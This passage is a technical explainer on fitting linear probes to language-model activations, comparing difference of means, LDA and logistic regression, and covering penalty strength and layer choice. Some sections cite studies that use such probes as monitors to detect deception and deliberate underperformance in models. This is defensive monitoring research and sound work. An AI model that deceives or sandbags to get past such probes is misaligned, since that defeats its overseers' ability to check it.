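where y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is the strength of the other feature. Averaging over many true statements removes f and the noise, and so does averaging over false ones. The difference of means is 2θₜ, exactly the direction of truth.

A probe along the truth direction θₜ would not be the most accurate one, because θ_f has a component along θₜ, so every change in f moves the score. Logistic regression reduces this interference by tilting w away from θₜ until it is nearly perpendicular to θ_f. The tilted probe makes fewer mistakes but no longer points along the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark cite work suggesting that non-perpendicular features may be typical in neural networks. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions can't give each one a direction perpendicular to all the rest.

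The same problem came up years earlier in brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. One picks up a brain signal mixed with a strong heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the brain signal is to subtract the second sensor's reading from the first, with weights of 1 and −1. Someone who took large weights as a sign of where the signal is would wrongly conclude that both sensors record it, and a surgeon who relied on that conclusion could remove the wrong tissue.

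Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, and they call the way the signal appears across the sensors a pattern. A filter has to amplify the signal and also suppress everything else, so its weights mix information about the signal with information about the noise. For a single filter w, they show that the corresponding pattern is proportional to

$$a \propto \Sigma_x\, w$$

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data. Applying this formula to LDA gives back μ₊ − μ₋. So difference of means and LDA don't compete to estimate the same quantity. Difference of means estimates the pattern, LDA estimates the filter, and the covariance converts one into the other.

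They also give a numerical example in which two classes have averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ only in the first channel. Because noise in the two channels is correlated, the LDA weights are proportional to (1, 2), giving the second channel twice the weight of the first even though it carries no information about the class on its own. The correlation between score and label rises from 0.83 for the first channel alone to 0.92 for LDA.

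The difference-of-means and LDA directions have different effects when used to erase a concept from activations. Marks and Tegmark draw on a theorem by Belrose and colleagues, which implies that if two classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess under any of the usual losses. Removing the component along μ₊ − μ₋ makes the averages equal, so it removes everything a linear probe could use. Removing the component along the LDA direction generally leaves the averages different, so a new linear probe can still find the concept.

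*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses this distinction to choose between the estimators. It aims to specify a concept rather than classify examples, and argues that the pattern suits that aim better. It defines a family of directions that runs from filter to pattern and tests it on Waterbirds, a set of bird images in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Results improved steadily as the direction moved closer to the pattern. The arithmetic doesn't support a general rule that difference of means resists confounds, even though the matching background in this test is a confound.

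The argument for difference of means depends on f being independent of truth. If f is on average higher for true statements, the difference of means becomes 2θₜ plus a multiple of θ_f, and the estimator can't separate the two. The result is the pattern of everything that changes with the label in the training data, which for the city statements includes how probable the text is.

### A worked example

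Suppose truth lies along (1, 0), with a value of +1 or −1. An independent nuisance feature with a variance of 1 lies along (0.6, 0.8), and each coordinate has additional noise with a variance of 0.25. The within-class covariance is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0.61 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.89\end{pmatrix}$$

Difference of means gives the direction (1, 0). Scores along it average +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of √0.61 ≈ 0.78 in each. If the scores are Gaussian and the threshold is halfway between the averages, accuracy is the standard normal distribution function at 1/0.78 ≈ 1.28, which is 90.0%.

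LDA gives a direction proportional to (0.89, −0.48), which is 28.3° away from the truth direction. The two classes have average scores of ±0.89, each with a standard deviation of 0.527, so accuracy is 95.4%. Logistic regression with unlimited data would find the same direction, because these classes are Gaussian with equal covariance.

The tilt works by making the probe less sensitive to the nuisance. A one-unit change in the nuisance moves the score 60% as far as a one-unit change in truth under difference of means, but only 17% as far under LDA.

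Suppose the nuisance in the test data lies along (0.6, −0.8) instead. Difference of means still scores 90.0%, because the nuisance has the same component along (1, 0) as before. LDA falls to 80.2%, because the tilt meant to cancel an upward-pointing nuisance amplifies a downward-pointing one. A one-unit change in the nuisance now moves the LDA score 1.03 times as far as a one-unit change in truth.

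A confound in the training data reverses the result. The nuisance again lies along (0.6, 0.8), but in training its average is 0.5 times the label, so it tends to be higher for true statements. Difference of means then points along (1.3, 0.4), tilted about 17° towards the nuisance. On test data without the confound, it scores 84.3%, while LDA scores 95.0%.

| Training data | Test data | Difference of means | LDA |
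|---|---|---|---|
| independent nuisance | same kind | 90.0% | 95.4% |
| independent nuisance | nuisance along (0.6, −0.8) | 90.0% | 80.2% |
| nuisance correlated with truth | same kind | 92.4% | 97.0% |
| nuisance correlated with truth | independent nuisance | 84.3% | 95.0% |

LDA does well against this confound because the nuisance has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, while its average shifts by only 0.5 in either direction. LDA gives little weight to such noisy directions, whereas difference of means adds the whole shift to its direction.

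A confound with little variation within each class has the opposite effect. Suppose that, within each class, the activations have a variance of 1 along truth and only 0.04 along a perpendicular confound, whose average in training is 0.3 times the label. LDA then gives the confound 7.5 times the weight of truth, because its low variance makes it look like a precise signal. On data with the confound, accuracy is 96.4% for LDA and 86.2% for difference of means. Without the confound, accuracy drops to 71.0% for LDA but only to 84.1% for difference of means.

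Neither estimator is more robust in general. Difference of means does better when nuisance features point in new directions, or when the training data contain a confound that hardly varies within each class. LDA does better when a noisy confound disappears, or when a nuisance becomes stronger but keeps its direction. If the nuisance in the first case had four times the variance at test time, LDA would score 93.5% and difference of means 77.9%.

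Marks and Tegmark use the covariance correction when the test data come from the same dataset as the training data, and plain difference of means when they come from another. This default is sensible if new data bring new nuisance directions, but wrong if the main risk is a noisy confound. Real changes in data combine several of these shifts, which may be why the measured gaps between estimators are often small and uneven. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), for example, difference of means beat logistic regression in all four models on one style of medical text, but the two differed little on the other styles.

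### How many examples each estimator needs

The worked example assumes that the builder knows the averages and the covariance exactly, but in practice the builder has to estimate them. For activations with 4,096 entries, each of the two averages has 4,096 numbers, and the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 300 examples, the estimated within-class covariance can have non-zero variance in at most 298 independent directions. The estimate has zero variance in at least 3,798 other directions, so the matrix has no inverse.

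To see what this costs, place the first case of the worked example in a space of 4,096 dimensions, with noise of variance 0.25 in every added dimension. The best possible accuracy is still 95.4%, and an exact difference of means still scores 90.0%. Standard approximations for large samples in many dimensions give these accuracies for estimated directions:

| Training examples, half in each class | Difference of means | LDA |
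|---|---|---|
| 200 | 77% | no inverse |
| 2,000 | 88% | no inverse |
| 5,000 | 89% | 74% |
| 11,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 20,000 | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 95% |

LDA overtakes difference of means only at about 11,000 examples, although it is the ideal classifier for this data. Estimating the covariance multiplies the separation between the classes, measured in standard deviations of the score, by roughly √(1 − d/n), where d is the number of entries in each activation vector and n is the number of examples. With 5,000 examples, that factor is 0.43. Separation falls because some directions by chance show too little variance in the sample, and inverting the estimated covariance gives them far too much weight.

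Difference of means is also inaccurate with small samples. With 200 examples, the estimated direction is about 66° from the true one, because small random errors in its 4,096 entries add up. This direction still classifies 77% of examples correctly, since most of the error lies in directions where activations vary little. Reasonable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the model's direction for truth, even if the estimator would find it with enough data.

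Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, proved a more general result for LDA with a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the covariance only in directions where the sample varies and ignores the rest. As the ratio of entries to examples grows without limit, its worst-case error approaches 50%. In their proof, the share of the difference between the classes that lies in the directions with measured variance shrinks to zero.

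They compared LDA with the independence rule, also called naive Bayes, which keeps the variance of each entry but sets all covariances to zero. This rule isn't quite difference of means, which ignores the variances as well. If a builder first divides every entry by its within-class standard deviation, however, difference of means becomes the independence rule. Bickel and Levina show that its worst-case accuracy approaches

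$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2\sqrt{K_0}}{1+K_0}\cdot\frac{c}{2}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function, Φ(c/2) is the best accuracy that any rule could guarantee, and K₀ is the largest possible ratio between the variances of the standardized data in different directions. The first factor is the one that limits the angle between difference of means and LDA.

If the best possible accuracy is 95%, the formula guarantees 89% for K₀ = 5 but only 72% for K₀ = 30. The guarantee is pessimistic. Bickel and Levina mention gene measurements from leukaemia patients for which K₀ is about 30 and naive Bayes did much better than Fisher's rule.

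Ignoring covariance can also fail badly. In their counterexample, every pair of entries has the same correlation, which creates one direction of very high variance. With 4,096 entries and a correlation of just 0.1, K₀ is about 456, and the guaranteed accuracy falls from 95% to 56%. A language model's activations may have a few such dominant directions. The guarantee for the independence rule also assumes that the class averages become small along a known ordering of the entries, and it uses estimates that shrink the later averages towards zero, which plain difference of means does not do.

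A builder can also add a constant λ to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix. As λ grows, the direction moves from LDA towards difference of means, which ignores the covariance. The matrix has an inverse for any positive λ, even with 300 examples. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* identifies this approach with regularized discriminant analysis, a method from 1989. More sophisticated estimates of the inverse exist for high-dimensional data, but *A Direct Approach to Sparse Discriminant Analysis in Ultra-high Dimensions* cautions that a better estimate does not necessarily produce a better classifier.

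Logistic regression avoids estimating a covariance, but it also needs enough examples to determine its weights. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares it with naive Bayes, which is generative because it models how the inputs of each class are distributed. Logistic regression is discriminative because it models only the label given the input. With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes. To get close to its best accuracy, however, it may need a number of examples proportional to the number of input features, while naive Bayes can need a number proportional only to the logarithm of the number of features.

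Naive Bayes can therefore be more accurate than logistic regression on small training sets and lose that advantage as the sets grow. Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 small public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each, and report that the results matched this pattern. They prove their results for a version of logistic regression that minimizes the number of training errors, and treat the usual log loss as an approximation to that objective.

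The logarithmic result may not apply to probes with thousands of inputs. It requires a fixed fraction of the inputs to each carry at least a fixed amount of information about the class, so adding inputs makes the classes easier to separate. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the added dimensions contain only noise, and the number of examples that difference of means needs for the same accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, not to its logarithm. Difference of means still needs fewer examples than unregularized LDA in that case.

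### Cost

Fitting any of the three estimators usually takes far less computation than running the language model to collect the activations. Difference of means needs one pass over the data and stores one running total per class, so a builder can update it with new examples without keeping the old activations.

LDA also stores a matrix, which takes about 67 megabytes in 32-bit numbers if each activation has 4,096 entries. Solving for the direction takes on the order of 4,096³, or 70 billion, arithmetic operations, which a modern processor can do in seconds. The number of operations grows with the cube of the activation's size, so joining the activations of ten layers into one vector would multiply it by about 1,000.

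Logistic regression passes over the data many times, requires a new fit for each candidate penalty, and needs held-out data to choose among those fits. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* used only the training split for difference of means, but chose its logistic regression and support vector machine probes by validation performance. With a few dozen labelled examples, the need for validation data may be the biggest drawback, because each example held out is one fewer for fitting the direction.

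## Choosing the strength of regularization

Fitting a probe, instead of averaging activations, requires choosing how heavily to penalize large weights. The usual penalty, L2 or ridge, is proportional to the squared length of w. Raising its strength from zero gradually turns the probe's direction from that of the unpenalized classifier to the difference of means, so choosing between the two estimators is partly a matter of setting the penalty strength.

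### From logistic regression to difference of means

Take the log loss averaged over n examples, add (λ/2)‖w‖², and leave the intercept b unpenalized. Let tᵢ be 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and let pᵢ be the probe's predicted probability that example i is positive. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to b and w are both zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_i (t_i-p_i)=0,\qquad \lambda w=\frac1n\sum_i (t_i-p_i)\,x_i$$

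As λ grows, w shrinks towards zero and every example gets nearly the same probability, whatever its activation. By the first equation, that probability must be π, the share of positives. Putting π in place of every pᵢ in the second equation gives

$$\lambda w\approx \pi\mu_+-\pi\big[\pi\mu_++(1-\pi)\mu_-\big]=\pi(1-\pi)(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

The direction is therefore the difference of means, whatever the balance of the classes. The predicted probabilities are all close to π at this point, so they are useless, but AUROC is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the length of w.

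The result holds only if the penalty excludes the intercept b. If the penalty also keeps b near zero, every pᵢ approaches one half, and w points along πμ₊ − (1−π)μ₋. When 10% of the examples are positive, this vector is mostly −μ₋, the mean activation of the negative examples with its sign reversed, and most of it is unrelated to the label.

### From LDA to difference of means

Ridge regression treats the labels as the numbers +1 and −1 and minimizes the mean squared error plus ε‖w‖². Its solution satisfies

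$$(\Sigma_x+\varepsilon I)\,w = 2\pi(1-\pi)(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the activations. This equals the within-class covariance Σ plus π(1−π)(μ₊−μ₋)(μ₊−μ₋)ᵀ. When the added term multiplies w, the result is some multiple of μ₊ − μ₋, so it can move to the right-hand side without changing the direction there:

$$w\;\propto\;(\Sigma+\varepsilon I)^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

This is the regularized discriminant analysis from the previous section, with LDA at ε = 0 and the difference of means at very large ε. *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (Treder, 2018) shows that, without the penalty, neither the class proportions nor the numbers used to code the labels affect the direction. The class proportions do affect the intercept, so a builder with unbalanced classes should set the threshold separately.

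Penalized logistic regression follows nearly the same path when the penalty is heavy. If the predicted probabilities vary only a little around π, they are roughly linear in the score, and the two conditions above give the ridge formula with ε = λ/(π(1−π)), or 4λ for balanced classes. With a light penalty, this approximation fails, and on separable data logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin direction instead of the LDA direction.

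The two-dimensional example from the previous section, in which an independent nuisance feature overlaps with truth, shows what the penalty does to accuracy:

| ε | Tilt away from truth | Accuracy on the same kind of data | Accuracy when the nuisance changes direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LDA) | 28.3° | 95.4% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 14.2° | 93.8% | 85.3% |
| 10 | 2.5° | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| very large (difference of means) | 0° | 90.0% | 90.0% |

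A builder who picked ε by accuracy on the same kind of data would choose 0, the worst choice for the last column.

These figures assume exact averages and covariances. When those are estimated, a penalty can also help on data like the training data. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) cites an earlier result that an infinite penalty is optimal at every sample size for two balanced Gaussian clouds. This makes sense when the clouds have the same variance in every direction, because the difference of means is then already the ideal direction and the estimated covariance only adds noise. The best penalty was finite for unbalanced clouds and for data with more extreme values than a Gaussian produces.

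Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to a penalty. For balanced classes, the first step from zero weights is exactly along the difference of means, and later steps turn towards the maximum-margin direction. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that, on separable data that satisfy a further assumption, the distance between the path of gradient descent and the path of penalized solutions shrinks to zero as training continues and the penalty weakens. A fit that stopped at an iteration limit is therefore also regularized, by an amount that was not deliberately chosen.

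### Why quiet directions get large weights

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied how the penalty affects whether a model uses the probe's direction. Their probes predict continuous quantities, such as a person's year of birth, by ordinary least squares or ridge regression.

Their argument begins by describing each activation by its coordinates along the principal components, a set of perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. The regression then splits into a separate problem for each component, and the weight on a component is

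$$w=\frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the target in the sample, and σ² is the variance of the coordinate. Emneby and colleagues add the penalty to the summed squared error, so λ/n plays the role of ε.

In a finite sample, a component unrelated to the target still has a nonzero covariance with it, typically about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. Without a penalty, the component's weight is about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. A penalty limits the weight to about σσ_f√n/λ, which shrinks with σ.

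For example, suppose a probe is trained on 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. A component that the model uses has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target. An unrelated component has a standard deviation of 0.01. Without a penalty, the useful component gets a weight of 0.5 and the unrelated one a weight of about 1.1. With λ = 10,000, the weights fall to 0.22 and 0.00009.

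A residual stream can have thousands of components whose covariance with the label is not clearly different from zero. In layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues found that 3,976 of the 4,096 components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero.

Textbooks have covered the instability of least squares along low-variance directions since 1970, mainly as a cause of poor prediction on new data. Emneby and colleagues are concerned with a problem that testing on held-out data can fail to reveal. A low-variance direction may have a small but real correlation with the target that recurs in every sample, even though the model's later layers never respond to that direction.

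### Testing the penalty by intervention

Emneby and colleagues compared their probes with distributed alignment search (DAS) on a toy network and on Llama-2-7B. DAS learns a direction by gradient descent on the results of interventions, without regard to prediction.

The toy model is a four-layer transformer trained to predict the next symbol from a random process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state, and those probabilities determine the correct output. The researchers fitted probes to predict these probabilities using every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise. They then shifted the activation until the probe gave a different set of probabilities, and compared the network's output with the correct output for that set.

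The Llama-2-7B experiment used 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19" and read the activation at the last token of the name. It paired a base prompt about one person with a source prompt about another, and replaced the base activation's component along the probe direction with the source's. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its expected decade on the base prompt should move to the source's decade. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference, in decades, between the expected decade after the replacement and the source's decade.

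| Test | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | no penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy | best ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | best ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
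| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

On Llama, the unpenalized probe predicted birth years best on the data it was fitted to, but intervening along its direction gave the same loss as not intervening. Intervening along the ridge probe's direction roughly halved that loss. The ridge direction was only 26.3° from the DAS direction, which is close, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Ridge fitting used intervention data only to choose among about a dozen penalties.

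The unpenalized probe fails partly because of how the test works. Activations barely vary along its direction, so swapping one person's value for another's hardly changes the activation. A larger push along the same direction might change the output, but it would also take the activation outside its natural range. To check whether the low-variance components might work in combination, the researchers used DAS to search the 100 components with the most weight in the unpenalized Llama probe, but found no direction with a useful effect.

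An ordinary validation set would have favored the ridge probe on Llama but the unpenalized probe in the toy network. On Llama, the unpenalized probe's loss rose from 0.05 on training data to 0.38 on held-out data, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In the toy network, the unpenalized probe predicted about ten times better than ridge on held-out sequences, yet it had almost no effect on the output. However, 91.5% of its squared weight was on a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. Almost any penalty or routine numerical cut-off would remove such a component, so the toy example proves that the problem can occur, but not how often.

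In both tests, the intervention loss fell and then rose as λ increased, although the probe loss rose throughout. On Llama, the ridge direction turned towards the DAS direction and then away from it. When λ is extremely large, the ridge weights become proportional to the covariances between the activations and the label, which for a yes-or-no label gives the difference-of-means direction. The direction found with a very heavy penalty therefore may not be the one the model uses.

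Sampling noise in high-variance directions may be one reason. The top principal component in this layer has a variance of 25,570 (a standard deviation of 160). With 8,000 examples, its covariance with birth year from chance alone is about 160/√8,000 ≈ 1.8. A direction with a variance of 3.83 could have a covariance of at most 1.96, even if it were perfectly correlated with birth year. Under an extreme penalty, noise from the top component could therefore get about as much weight as the real signal. At λ = 10,000 that component's weight is negligible, because the formula divides by its large variance. A difference of means is exposed to the same noise whenever a few components dominate the activations.

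*Pretty Linear Liars* is a workshop paper with results from one language model and one property. Even the best ridge direction gave only partial control, reducing the typical error from about 3.7 decades to 2.7, while DAS reached 2.5. The targets are continuous, whereas most probes in practice are logistic classifiers. The formula carries over to least squares on ±1 labels, but nobody has repeated the intervention sweep for logistic probes, which Emneby and colleagues name as the next step. They prove that an unpenalized probe tends to pick up quiet directions, but they only observe, in their two tests, that ridge finds the direction the model uses.

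*Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which fits linear probes to a model's compressed representations of molecules, instead favors unpenalized regression for steering because a penalty may shrink or rotate the direction. The formulas above show that the penalty does rotate it, but this is a problem only if the unpenalized direction is the right one, and in Llama-2-7B it was not. In a representation without very low-variance directions, the penalized and unpenalized directions would differ less, and the preference for unpenalized regression would be more defensible.

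### What a given penalty means

A reported penalty strength λ means little without the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 has the same effect as dividing λ by 100, because weights one-tenth the size then give the same scores. If activations have larger norms in later layers, a fixed λ penalizes the probes there less, so differences between layers in probes trained on raw activations are partly due to regularization.

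Many builders therefore standardize first, subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation sⱼ. Bajwa and Poesio did this before fitting with λ = 10, a setting they took from an earlier deception study. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), another deception study, also standardized its activations, but λ = 1 worked best in its sweep.

Standardizing also changes where a heavy penalty leads. In standardized units, the limit is still the difference of means, but each weight must be divided by sⱼ to apply the probe to raw activations. Each entry of the difference of means has then been divided by sⱼ twice:

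$$w_j\;\propto\;\frac{(\mu_+-\mu_-)_j}{s_j^2}$$

After standardizing, the heavy-penalty limit of logistic regression is close to the independence rule that Bickel and Levina analysed. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in an entry with a standard deviation of 10, and by 0.5 in an entry with a standard deviation of 0.5. Difference of means gives the first entry twice the weight of the second, while the heavy-penalty limit gives the second 200 times the weight of the first. Standardizing doesn't remove low-variance directions, since a combination of entries can have almost no variance even if each entry has a variance of 1.

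*LogisticRegression* in the Python library scikit-learn applies a penalty unless the user turns it off. The default C = 1 corresponds to λ = 1/n in the formula with the averaged loss. That is 0.005 with 200 examples and 0.00005 with 20,000, so two probes trained with C = 1 can differ a hundredfold in how heavily the penalty counts. From version 1.10, scikit-learn replaces C with alpha = 1/C, so a larger number now means a stronger penalty.

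Two other details of the library affect the direction. Its liblinear solver penalizes the intercept, which matters for unbalanced classes, as shown above. According to the documentation, unpenalized fitting requires that the entries of the activations have no linear dependencies, which is impossible when the dataset has fewer examples than each activation has entries.

### Sweeping the penalty

The usual way to choose a penalty is to try values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, give a complete recipe for logistic regression. They standardize with statistics from the training set only, then fit 100 penalties, with λn running from 10,000 down to 0.01. Each fit starts from the previous solution, which saves time. They keep the penalty with the highest validation accuracy, choosing the heavier one if there is a tie. They then refit on the training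 and validation data together, rescaling λ so that λn stays the same.

The range of regularization strengths to try has to be wide. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which uses ridge regression to predict facts such as the locations of places, searched strengths up to 1,000 for most of its data but up to 100,000 for transformer activations. The best strength for Llama-2-7B in the birth-year test was 10,000, which is outside the shorter range. If the best strength is at either end of the range, the builder should extend the range.

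Sweeping the regularization strength can take very little compute for ridge regression. Treder evaluates a method that computes the exact cross-validated predictions from a single fit to all the data, and finds it up to 10,000 times faster than refitting for every fold. The method works for folds of any composition, so near-copies of a prompt can stay in the same fold.

Gao and colleagues compared the tuned probe with logistic regression at a fixed λ = 1/n, which is the scikit-learn default, and with difference of means on raw activations. They used six datasets and six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and chose the layer by validation accuracy. Averaging their results over the models gives these test accuracies:

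| Dataset | Difference of means | Logistic, default penalty | Logistic, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| STSA (sentiment) | 91.0% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| Sarcasm | 86.7% | 91.7% | 92.7% |
| CounterFact | 79.8% | 80.0% | 84.3% |
| HateXplain | 70.0% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| Common | 69.9% | 67.1% | 73.4% |

Tuning the penalty made no difference on the easy city statements but improved results by about six points on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. On Common, difference of means did better than the default logistic probe but worse than the tuned one on all six models. A study that compares the two estimators without tuning the penalty can therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which is better. The comparison isn't entirely fair to difference of means, though, because that probe had neither standardized activations nor a tuned threshold. All of these tests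 also used data from the same source as the training set.

Tuning also made the direction more stable. Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the examples, refitted, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions. The median similarity over 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 for the tuned probe and 0.81 for the default one. On average, difference of means was more stable than either.

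A builder can run a stricter version by fitting the probe separately on two halves of the data and comparing the directions. If the errors in the two directions are perpendicular, as Gao and colleagues assume in their theoretical model, the cosine between the directions is the square of each one's cosine with the direction that unlimited data would give. If the cosine between them is 0.25, each is about 60° from the unlimited-data direction. This comparison measures only sampling noise. Both halves share any confound in the data, so a stable direction can still be wrong.

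### What to select on

Accuracy on data similar to the training set is often not enough to choose the regularization strength. Tiwari and colleagues fitted a logistic truth probe to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with C = 0.01, 0.1, 1 and no penalty. Training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, but the sparse-autoencoder features with the largest weights changed a lot across these settings. They left the probe out of their main analysis because the features it relied on depended on an arbitrary choice of regularization strength.

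Validation accuracy is a better guide, but it is noisy. With 200 validation examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so many of the penalties tried may be indistinguishable from the best one. Choosing the strongest penalty whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best lowers accuracy only slightly on data similar to the training set, and usually gives a more stable direction.

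If a monitor will be used on new kinds of text, the builder can choose the penalty, like the layer, using a dataset from a different source than the training data. In the two-dimensional example, the heaviest penalty works best on a dataset where the nuisance changes direction, while the probe does best without a penalty on data similar to the training set.

Even a well-chosen penalty can improve transfer only so much. Ridge multiplies the unpenalized weight on each principal component by σ²/(σ² + λ/n), where σ² is the component's variance, so it cannot remove a high-variance confound while keeping a lower-variance component that carries the concept. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) instead kept a few components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations and discarded the rest. With a suitable subset, the probe did nearly as well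 on three new deception datasets as probes trained directly on them. To choose components without using the new data, they had a language model judge whether the examples at the two extremes of each component suggested a general form of deception. This closed 78% of the gap to the directly trained probe on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on one about deliberate underperformance.

Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect under intervention. This suits steering a model, but it requires knowing what the model should output after the change. The correct output is known for birth years, but there is no agreed correct output for a model made 20% more deceptive. Testing interventions also takes more work than ordinary validation, and it is unclear how much better the resulting penalty is. On Llama, the ridge probe already had a lower held-out loss than the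 probe with no penalty. The paper reports held-out losses for only those two probes, so the penalty with the lowest held-out loss might have been just as effective.

*RAPTOR* doesn't answer this either, although it is meant for steering. It mainly measures success by whether adding the direction moves the probe's own prediction to an extreme, which a large enough push along w will always achieve. Gao and colleagues also had a language model judge the steered text, and their probe controlled sentiment better than GCS, a method that represents a concept as a distribution over directions. They did not use that test to compare their probe with the default penalty or the difference of means.

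## Choosing the layer

The layer determines which directions are available to a probe, and the estimator and penalty determine which of them it uses. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a token's activation changes with depth, and a property that is easy to read at one layer may be absent a few layers earlier.

### What is readable at which depth

Early layers mostly represent surface features of the text, such as which word a token is. More abstract properties, such as whether a sentence is true, tend to become readable towards the middle layers. The last layers increasingly represent the word the model is about to produce.

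A probe that reads the full stop at the end of a statement can't beat chance before the first layer, because the model looks up that vector by token and it is the same in every statement. If the statement says that a city is in a particular country, attention has to bring in the city and the country, and the model has to relate the two, before the full stop's vector can encode whether the statement is true. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the early layers were uninformative and that true and false statements separated rapidly in the early-middle layers. The separation came later for statements with a more complicated logical structure, such as two claims joined by "and".

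In Marks and Tegmark's experiment with Toronto and Chicago, pasting activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, also changed the model's answer. Those activations already encoded the answer. When Marks and Tegmark applied the model's output step directly to them, the top-ranked tokens were words like "true" and "TRUE". A probe that reads there detects what the model is about to output, so it is unsuitable for catching a model that outputs something it represents as false.

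The final layer is therefore often a poor default. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares it with a fixed choice at 60% of the model's depth, on 24 text tasks and nine models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families. The fixed choice did better on 21 tasks and in 77.8% of the 216 combinations of model and task. Depth may not explain all of the improvement, because the fixed choice also read the output of a normalization step inside the layer instead of the residual stream.

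### Running and reporting a sweep

To choose a layer for a property, a builder fits one probe per layer and plots performance against depth. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026), which probes for whether a document is relevant to a search query, uses a sound version of this procedure. It fits a ridge probe at every layer and chooses both the layer and the penalty on separate validation queries. It also reports an "oracle" result for the layer that did best on the test set. The gap between the two results, part of which is luck, is the most that a better choice of layer could have gained on that test set.

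Probing a subset of a large model's layers saves time. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probes twelve evenly spaced layers per model and finds that picking the best one on the test data inflates accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019. Its preliminary runs probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more layers to choose from and so more chances of a high maximum accuracy.

Some studies search over other choices along with the layer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) fits a probe for every pair of layer and token position near the end of the prompt, and *How well do truth probes generalise?* defines a probe by its layer, training dataset and algorithm. Searching jointly makes sense because the choices interact; for example, a token can carry the answer at layer 20 but nothing useful at layer 10.

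Layer numbers are hard to compare between models with different numbers of layers, so researchers usually report relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 15 is 38% of the way through the 40 layers of LLaMA-2-13B but 47% of the way through a 32-layer model. A report should also state how it numbers the layers, because some software uses layer 0 for the token vectors before the first layer, while other software uses it for the first layer's output. In a 32-layer model, this changes the relative depth by 3 percentage points.

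Relative depth makes curves comparable across models, but a relative depth that works well in one model may not work well in another, even in the same family. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) estimated the peak layer for detecting deception in four sizes of Gemma 3. The median peak was at 50% of depth in the 1B model, 17.6% in the 4B, 64.6% in the 12B and 41.9% in the 27B.

The peak in the 4B model is at layer 6 of 34, which is suspiciously early for a concept as abstract as deception. A probe there may be detecting the wording of the instructions that told the model to deceive. The study therefore excludes the first 30% of layers from its main results, to avoid confounds from the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation). This is a reasonable precaution whenever the two classes come from different prompts, although probes can still detect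 the wording in much later layers.

### How the truth direction rotates

Probes trained on two different layers can both be accurate but have learned different things. Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and their negations, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". In early layers, the direction from false to true in one set was opposite to that in the other. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and aligned in layers after that.

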